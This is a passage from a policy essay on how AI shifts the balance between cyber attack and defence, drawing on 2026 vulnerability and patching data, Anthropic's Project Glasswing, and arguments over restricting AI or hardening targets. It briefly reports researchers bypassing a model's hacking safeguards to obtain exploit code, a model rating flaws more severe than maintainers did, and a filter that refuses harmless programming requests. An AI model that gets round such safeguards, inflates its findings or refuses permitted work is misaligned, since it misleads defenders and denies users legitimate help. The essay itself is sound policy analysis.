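Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, questioned the view, held by most scholars and policymakers, that computer attacks are easier than defence. She argued that the balance between attack and defence can be judged only for particular skills and technologies, by comparing the value of each side's operations to that side with their cost. She tested this on Stuxnet, an American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility that used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. She concluded that an organisation's abilities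 matter a great deal, and that attackers have less of an advantage against physical equipment than against information networks.

Slayton adds in her policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that both attack and defence get easier as organisations become better at managing complex technology. An easy tool might shift the balance by giving attackers some of an organisation's skill, while a school with no security staff gets no matching help unless somebody provides an easy defensive tool too. Attackers should therefore gain most against organisations that run complicated systems badly, which fits the open login pages and weak passwords in the 2026 firewall break-ins.

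AI could help defenders more than attackers and still leave attackers ahead, so which side AI will help is a separate question from which side has the advantage now. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) focuses on which side AI will help. It notes that scholars tend to think attackers have the advantage now, though they don't all agree.

### More effort can help attackers first

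Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio of attack to defence spending an attacker needs to win can change as both sides invest more. Even if $3 million of attack beats $1 million of defence, $6 million may not beat $2 million. A version of their invasion model with round numbers shows why.

Imagine a border with ten places to attack, each with room for 1,000 attackers. To break through, the attackers at a place must outnumber the defenders there by more than two to one, and they lose two men for every defender. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his men evenly.

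- With 1,000 men on each side, the defender has 100 at each place. The attacker sends everyone to one place, loses 200 and gets 800 through.
- With 3,000 on each side, the attacker strikes at three places and gets 1,200 through.
- With 5,000 on each side, there are 500 defenders at every place, and nobody gets through.

When both sides add troops, the attacker can at first exploit more gaps in the defence, but as the numbers keep growing, the defender can close them. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern when attackers and defenders both search for software flaws. A better search tool has the same effect as adding searchers, because each side finds more flaws for the same effort.

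### A program with ten flaws

Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have a chance *p* of finding any one of them. A flaw is open to the attacker if he has found it and the defender has not:

*open flaws = 10 × p × (1 − p)*

This assumes that the defender fixes everything he finds. The table also shows what happens if he fixes only half and either keeps the rest secret or publishes them all.

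| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | Fixes all | Fixes half, keeps the rest secret | Fixes half, publishes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 5.05 |

When *p* is 0.1, the attacker finds one flaw on average, and the defender's search reduces that only to 0.9. Eric Rescorla argued similarly in 2005 that searching for flaws does defenders little good, because a flaw a defender finds is unlikely to be one an attacker also has. This is roughly true when both sides find few flaws, but when both find nearly all of them, the defender's search removes almost every flaw the attacker could have used.

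That happens only if the defender also repairs what he finds. If he fixes a share *r* of his finds and keeps the rest secret, the formula becomes:

*open flaws = 10 × p × (1 − r × p)*

If the defender fixes half or fewer of the flaws he finds (*r* ≤ 0.5), the number of open flaws never falls as search improves. If he fixes more than half, it eventually falls, but he must fix about 91% to end up with no more open flaws than he had at *p* = 0.1. A flaw counts as fixed only once the fix is installed on users' computers.

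Comparing the last two columns shows that keeping unfixed flaws secret denies the attacker 1.25 flaws when *p* is 0.5, but only 0.05 when it is 0.99, because the attacker can then find them himself. As search tools improve, defenders therefore gain less by keeping flaws secret and more by fixing them quickly.

The example assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same AI model, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case, both find the same five and the defender fixes them all, leaving the attacker none to exploit. The example also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add some with almost every new version. If they add flaws faster than defenders find and fix them, the later phase that favours defenders never arrives.

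Some attacks don't follow this pattern. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works half the time. On average, five of 10 missiles get through, and so do 50 of 100, because the defender never manages to cover every path. Many of the harms in this history are probably more like missiles than flaws. A city can't guard every crowded place against a bomb, and attackers can always find new tricks to persuade people to open an attachment.

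### Did repair keep up in 2026?

People found more software flaws in 2026. By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries that year in the CVE list, a public register of such flaws, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count, a day later, was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributed the increase mainly to AI-assisted searching.

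VulnCheck estimated that attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%. At that rate, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, warns against calculating this share, since the register of flaws has grown partly because more organisations can now add entries to it.

Counting exploited flaws directly avoids that problem. Google's threat researchers found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total. Exploitation grew, but it seems to have grown more slowly than discovery, since monthly disclosures doubled between January and August.

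The Google researchers attributed the rise mainly to flaws that already had a fix, not to a large number of zero-days. They thought attackers might find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program than to search for unknown flaws. The comparison can reveal a flaw that the defender has already found, which attackers can then use against owners who are slow to install the fix.

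### Three days against 87

In the third quarter of 2026, attackers took an average of three days to start exploiting high-severity flaws, according to the security firm Rapid7 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). In the same firm's data, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). System owners were much slower, taking a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to use, according to Moody's (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The figures come from different samples, so we can't simply subtract one from the other, but sampling differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

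Another widely quoted figure makes firms look slower to fix flaws than they are. Zorz (2026) reports in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* that among 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. But a snapshot of open flaws leaves out the flaws already fixed. Suppose a firm finds 100 flaws a month, fixes 90 within a week and never fixes the other 10. After three years, almost nine in ten of its open flaws would be more than 90 days old, even though it had fixed most flaws within a week.

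A case from November shows how little time owners may have. OpenEMR is free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it on 8 November, and attackers were exploiting five of them within 24 hours, according to Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*. VulnCheck saw this on decoy copies that it had left vulnerable, so the case doesn't show how many clinics attackers broke into. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, but from only 12 internet addresses, so there may have been few attackers.

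### 217 fixes or 629?

Software owners can't install a fix until someone has written it. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used its Mythos model to search open-source software for flaws in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of early November, the programme's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, while 4,866 more had gone to maintainers, the people who look after the software. The count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which adds that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

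Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure, 629 patched out of 5,087 reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has since released a fix. The share fixed is about 4% by the first count and 12% by the second. The higher figure is the better measure of repair, though it doesn't show how many users installed the fixes.

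Both figures are far below the half that defenders need in the ten-flaw example. Taken literally, that would mean better searching only adds to what attackers can use, but there are several reasons to think the position is less bad:

- Many reports are recent. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between early September and early November, so maintainers had had little time to act on those.
- Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, so an attacker would have to find the flaw independently.
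- The ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products with the same model.
- Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

People are the main constraint on repair. In October Anthropic had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). AI had made finding flaws much easier, but not checking them. Some of the work falls on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down earlier in the year, Techzine reported. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so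 both have an interest in how people judge the programme.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Its job was much easier in one respect, because one company employs the engineers and its customers can get hundreds of fixes in a single update. Anthropic's reports went to 680 separate projects, and each project needs someone to check the report, write the fix and release it.

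Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that totals like Microsoft's are a poor measure of safety, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) report in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that exploitation is concentrated in a small group of high-impact flaws. Defenders can therefore do well without fixing everything. Suppose attackers will use 14 of 1,000 flaws. Fixing 500 at random would leave about seven of the 14 open, while fixing the right 14 would leave none. Nobody can identify those 14 perfectly in practice, but even a rough guess can do more good than doubling the number of fixes.

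So far, AI may have helped defenders find flaws more than it has helped attackers exploit them. A VulnCheck researcher said so in July, when attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws found with AI, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, though investigators can easily miss it. By the end of September, Google's researchers were warning that hackers were getting better at using AI to study patches. The 2026 evidence therefore suggests that defenders are in a reasonable position to find flaws but a poor one to repair them, and attackers seem to be taking advantage of the weakness in repair.

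### How long did earlier defences take?

Response times varied widely across the historical cases. The dates in the table are approximate, and choosing another starting point could change some of them by decades.

| Threat | Defence | From first threat to defence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful crossbows | Full plate armour | 1100s to early 1400s | More than 250 years |
| Handguns | Breastplates that stopped a musket ball | Early 1400s to late 1500s | About 150 years |
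| Wall-breaking cannon | Bastion forts | 1430s to 1520s for the first forts, 1650 for Lucca's | 90 to more than 200 years |
| Concealed wheellocks | Bans on carrying them | About 1500 to 1517–1518 | Under 20 years, with weak results |
| Dynamite | National controls on explosives | 1867 to 1875 in Britain, 1917 in the United States | 8 to 50 years, with bombings continuing |
| Internet worms | Windows firewall on by default | 1988 to 2004 | About 16 years |
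| Exploit kits | Faster updates and safer browsers, with arrests | 2006 to 2016 | About 10 years |
| Mirai | Laws against shared passwords | 2016 to 2020 in California, 2024 in Britain, 2027 in the European Union | 3 to 11 years |

Laws generally came faster than physical defences, but a law can take effect long before it protects anyone, as the Italian handgun bans did. The quick legal responses are therefore not comparable with the slow spread of armour, because armour protected the people who wore it.

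Much of the delay came from how long people keep things. A city could not simply replace its walls when a new gun appeared. Cameras and routers have the same problem on a smaller scale. If they last ten years and owners replace them at a steady rate, half of the unsafe ones will still be in use five years after every maker has switched to unique passwords. By contrast, a software update can change a product the owner already has.

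It also mattered who paid for protection. Each soldier or city had to buy its own, whereas Microsoft could pay once for a safer default and give it to every customer. Camera makers could have done the same with passwords, but weak passwords mostly harmed strangers.

Security improved fastest where one party could update everyone, as Deutsche Telekom and the browser makers could. But each clinic that runs its own copy of OpenEMR may need someone to install the fix. So two organisations with the same flaw can be exposed for very different lengths of time.

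Defenders today respond much faster than armourers did, but the tools they face also spread faster. Crossbows and handguns took generations to spread, which gave armourers and builders time to adapt, whereas the Mirai malware spread within hours. Defenders struggle most when people can copy a tool in seconds but owners replace its targets only every ten or twenty years.

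## Should governments restrict AI tools or harden the targets?

Governments have good reason to both restrict AI tools and harden the targets. For computer attacks, restrictions will probably hold for only months, so most of the lasting protection has to come from hardening. The case for restriction is stronger in biology, where one successful attack could kill far more people and defences take longer to build. Writers disagree more about how long a restriction can last and what it would cost to maintain than about which measures help.

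### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for nonproliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It argues for letting a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restricting it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe.

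They put AI that can help engineer a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure in the restricted group. A pathogen copies itself, cures take a long time to develop, and many viral diseases still have none. Power and water systems may run for years without patches, because operators can't shut them down or the software's maker has gone out of business. A novice with a capable AI tool could therefore attack targets that nobody can repair in time.

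Hendrycks and colleagues propose a plan with three parts. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, with licences, inspections and chips that check their own location. AI companies would protect their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, from thieves and disloyal staff. They would also build safeguards into the models the public uses. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's abilities, because nobody can recall a published model.

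In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson gives a different reason to doubt that ordinary adaptation will be enough, based on the view that AI will soon build better AI. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Past contests, such as guns against armour, eventually settled into a new balance, but if AI does improve itself, defenders who have adapted to one model may soon face a very different one. Thompson concludes that AI is not a normal technology, and says he can understand a government stopping companies from selling AI products that are too dangerous, though he doesn't specify which products or how a government should stop them.

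### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answer Thompson in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and support their case with three episodes from computing:

- **Worms.** Governments did not respond to internet worms by restricting computers. Software makers improved browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically and paid people to report flaws.
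- **Automated bug-finders.** Programs called fuzzers feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. They have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems.
- **Encryption.** The US government restricted exports of encryption software, put a programmer under criminal investigation and proposed giving itself a way to read private messages. Courts and officials later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking.

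Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI restrictions to escalate. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by only months, so a government that wanted lasting control would have to restrict them and license new models. A defence that relied only on these restrictions would fail suddenly if somebody found a much cheaper way to train a model.

Encryption is the weakest of their examples, because it mostly protects the people who use it. Hendrycks and colleagues' own test would probably have allowed it to spread. The fuzzer example is better, but a fuzzer only finds the flaw, and a skilled person still had to turn it into an attack. AI agents can now do some of that work. Worms are the closest match, and defences against them worked, though slowly.

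Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet years were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They also acknowledge that resilience requires many organisations to act together, with laws and money from a federal government that has done little so far. That difficulty is probably the best argument against relying on resilience alone, because a government can order one company to withdraw a model in an afternoon but can't secure every hospital that quickly.

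### Buying time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, takes a position between the other two. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier but doubts that anyone can restrict a given ability for long. The newest models cost more and more to train, so only a few companies can build them, but matching an older model's abilities gets cheaper every year. A terrorist needs a model that is good enough for the attack, which doesn't have to be the newest one.

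Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give figures that show how fast the cost can fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If the cost kept falling at that rate, it would be:

*cost after t years = $4.6 million × 10^(−t/2)*

That gives $46,000 after four years. A rule meant to control every model with that ability would at first cover a few large companies and eventually thousands of small firms and individuals. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about traces in ordinary soil.

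She would instead treat the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available as an adaptation buffer. Defenders could use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest models' skills into security products, and stockpile protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of dangerous models for a limited time, or by testing models early to learn sooner what is coming.

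Some people reply that defenders don't need a buffer if they always have newer AI than the attackers. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, but that preparation still matters. A better model may design a vaccine sooner, for example, but people still have to manufacture and administer it. She also accepts that her plan could fail if the buffer is too short, several threats arrive at once, or a new technique suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking.

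### How long is the buffer?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on computer-attack skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated attacks with many steps. Those tests matter more for novices, who need the AI to carry out most of the attack.

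These figures describe the past. As *How far behind are open models?* explains, we can measure the age of the closed models that today's open models match, but defenders want to know when open models will match today's best closed ones, which requires a forecast. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like its restricted Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards.

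In his July essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier argued that safeguards will fail in the long run because people will share open models that lack them, as script kiddies shared attack tools. He thought that making companies report malicious requests to the authorities could buy "a few months at best". He also wrote that open models, especially several working together, are just as good as the leading closed ones. The measured lags of open models behind closed ones suggest that this claim was too pessimistic, at least for single models. Safeguards can also be useful while the lag lasts, since the study of hacking forums found that they discouraged novices up to the end of 2025.

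The value of delaying a dangerous model by a few months depends on how quickly the targets can be fixed or replaced. Suppose owners install half of the outstanding fixes for their software every three months. After a five-month buffer, 31% of the flaws would still be open, and another six months of delay would cut that to 8%. If the targets were instead devices that cannot be updated and that owners replace every ten years, about 96% of the unsafe devices would still be in use after five months and 91% after eleven.

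### Comparing the measures

Bernardi and colleagues sort measures by where they interrupt the path from an AI model to harm. Some change the model itself or who can use it. The rest take the model's spread as given and help society avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. The table applies their scheme to the measures discussed here.

| Aim | Computer attacks | Biological attacks | Still works once anyone can run the model? |
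|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model or its users | Delayed release, identity checks | Filters on dangerous questions | No |
| Avoid harmful use | Detecting intruders, prosecuting attackers | Screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials | Yes |
| Defend | Installing patches, requiring a second login step | Protective equipment, vaccination in advance | Yes |
| Remedy | Backup power, plans for rapid repair | Treatments, rapid production of new vaccines | Yes |

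Restricting access can mean withholding an AI model or controlling the materials needed for an attack. Withholding a model stops working once somebody publishes another that is just as good. Controls on materials can keep working after that, because a model can't supply the materials.

A society also has to carry out these measures in time. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and measuring whether it worked. They point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

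### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing, the Anthropic programme behind the repair figures given earlier, is an attempt to use an adaptation buffer. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so they could search their own software for flaws. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

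Mozilla offers some of the best evidence that the programme helped. While testing the model, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla controls its own code and can update most users automatically, so it could fix the flaws and deliver the fixes quickly. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had much more trouble keeping up.

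The number of serious flaws may also be inflated. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared how Claude and the maintainers rated the same flaws in open-source software. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Secrecy protects users who have not yet installed a fix, but makes the results hard for outsiders to check. None of these figures measures how many attacks the programme prevented.

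Defenders had only a short head start. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack. The organisations invited on 2 June were therefore only a week ahead of the public, although the safeguards kept the most dangerous abilities from ordinary users for longer.

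### Checking who the user is

OpenAI is focusing more on verifying its users and less on limiting what its models will do, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme was due to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI has also promised $10 million in credits to teams working on defence.

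OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malicious programs or check that a fix works. A smaller group can use a more permissive model to test systems by attacking them with the owner's consent. That model is not meant to be much more capable than the ordinary one, so the company is mainly deciding whom to trust with abilities the ordinary model already has.

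Anthropic has a similar scheme for security professionals. These checks avoid some of the harm of a general ban, because vetted defenders can keep using a tool that the company denies to others. But as with the old gun licences, a trusted person can pass the tool on or lose control of it. William of Orange's killer seems to have got his pistols from one of William's own guards. OpenAI now requires users with the most access to protect their accounts against stolen logins, but this doesn't stop a trusted user from deliberately giving someone else access. Its May announcement quoted satisfied security companies but gave no figures on attacks prevented or flaws fixed.

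### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026 the US government tried a much blunter restriction. It ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected defenders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

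Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could find the same flaws. If so, the order denied people one tool while leaving others that could do the same job. Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although they could still use older models.

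The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refuses more harmless programming requests. So the order probably improved the safeguards, but a private warning might have done the same with less disruption. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models and asks for a transparent process set out in law. The company has an interest in how people judge the episode.

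When one country restricts a tool, users can also look for it elsewhere. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes that the United States and China agree on common safeguards. Rivalry between states similarly weakened the Italian gun controls. In the same collection, Michael O'Hanlon warns that AI and biology will be harder to police than nuclear weapons, because computers and laboratories are much less conspicuous than nuclear sites.

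### Screening DNA orders

Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can screen orders before filling them by checking the customer and comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens. Screening is one of the few measures that all sides support. Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a model for AI safeguards, Toner recommends more of it, and Kapoor and Narayanan list it among the ways to build resilience without controlling AI.

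Screening is attractive because it would apply equally to buyers who learned from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also adds an obstacle that novices in the laboratory trial did not face, because they were given the materials.

There is much less evidence of how well it works. Neither Toner nor Kapoor and Narayanan report how many dangerous orders it has stopped. Biological attacks are so rare that a year without one proves little, and a refused customer may have had an innocent purpose. A more useful test would have authorised experts place suspicious orders and count how many companies refuse. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps like these.

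The share of companies that screen orders matters as much as how accurately they screen. If nine in ten companies screened perfectly, a buyer who chose one at random would fail 90% of the time, but one who knew of a company that didn't screen would never fail. Partial screening is better at stopping careless novices than well-informed attackers, as with the European controls on ingredients for explosives. O'Hanlon would also check people who want access to advanced synthesis tools, since those tools might let them avoid placing an order.

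### Does the history carry over?

The history of crossbows, dynamite and exploit kits mostly favours hardening over bans. But AI differs from those cases in at least five ways, some of which strengthen the argument for restriction.

A single attacker could do far more harm with a pathogen than with any earlier deskilled weapon. The deadliest anarchist bomb killed a few dozen people, and cities could survive many such attacks while police learned how to prevent them. A contagious disease might leave no chance to learn from a first mistake. If 100 people a year each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing such an outbreak, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 10%. Few governments would accept that risk for a disaster that could kill millions. The possibility of harm on this scale strengthens the case for nonproliferation, but only for the few abilities that could cause it. It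 also favours measures such as DNA screening, which could reduce the risk for many years, whereas withholding a model might reduce it for only one year.

Armourers had decades to adapt to the crossbow, but AI tools now change within months, so an organisation that plans its security once a year may miss an entire generation of models. This pace makes it less likely that resilience will develop by itself. It also weakens the case for permanent nonproliferation, because an open-weight model may make a rule obsolete while a government is still drafting it. The pace favours Toner's approach most, since a delay of a few months is the restriction most likely to hold, but the delay helps only if defenders have decided beforehand how to use it.

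Some AI systems can carry out much of an attack without a skilled user. A crossbow still needed someone to aim it, and Mafiaboy had to gather his own hacked computers, but in the JadePuffer attack an AI agent corrected its own mistakes in seconds. As long as the most capable agents run on a company's computers, this autonomy strengthens the case for restriction, because the company can watch the whole attack and stop it. Once equally good agents run on anyone's computer, nobody can do that, and hardening becomes more important. Defenders can also use agents to find and repair flaws. AI agents change less in biology for now, because someone still has to do the laboratory work.

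Protecting people from disease is slower than patching software. Mozilla can fix a browser once and send the repair to everyone, but a vaccine must be developed, tested, manufactured and given to each person. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger in biology than in most of computing. It is weaker against defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Masks can be stockpiled before an outbreak, and monitoring can detect an unfamiliar disease. Toner also suggests drugs that work against many viruses. These take years to prepare, which is a reason to start before the dangerous model exists.

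Finally, the known cases are ones that societies survived. Suppose ten inventions each had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation. The chance of surviving all ten would be about 35%, but any historian alive afterwards would see ten successes out of ten. Past survival is therefore weak evidence that the next invention is safe. This supports the caution behind nonproliferation, but it doesn't show that nonproliferation works, because the record of nuclear controls has the same survivorship bias. The bias is weaker for smaller disasters, which leave witnesses. Siena lost its independence despite its new walls, and many of the peoples Europeans conquered had no time to adapt to European weapons. If the history included more of these defeats, adaptation would probably look slower and less reliable.
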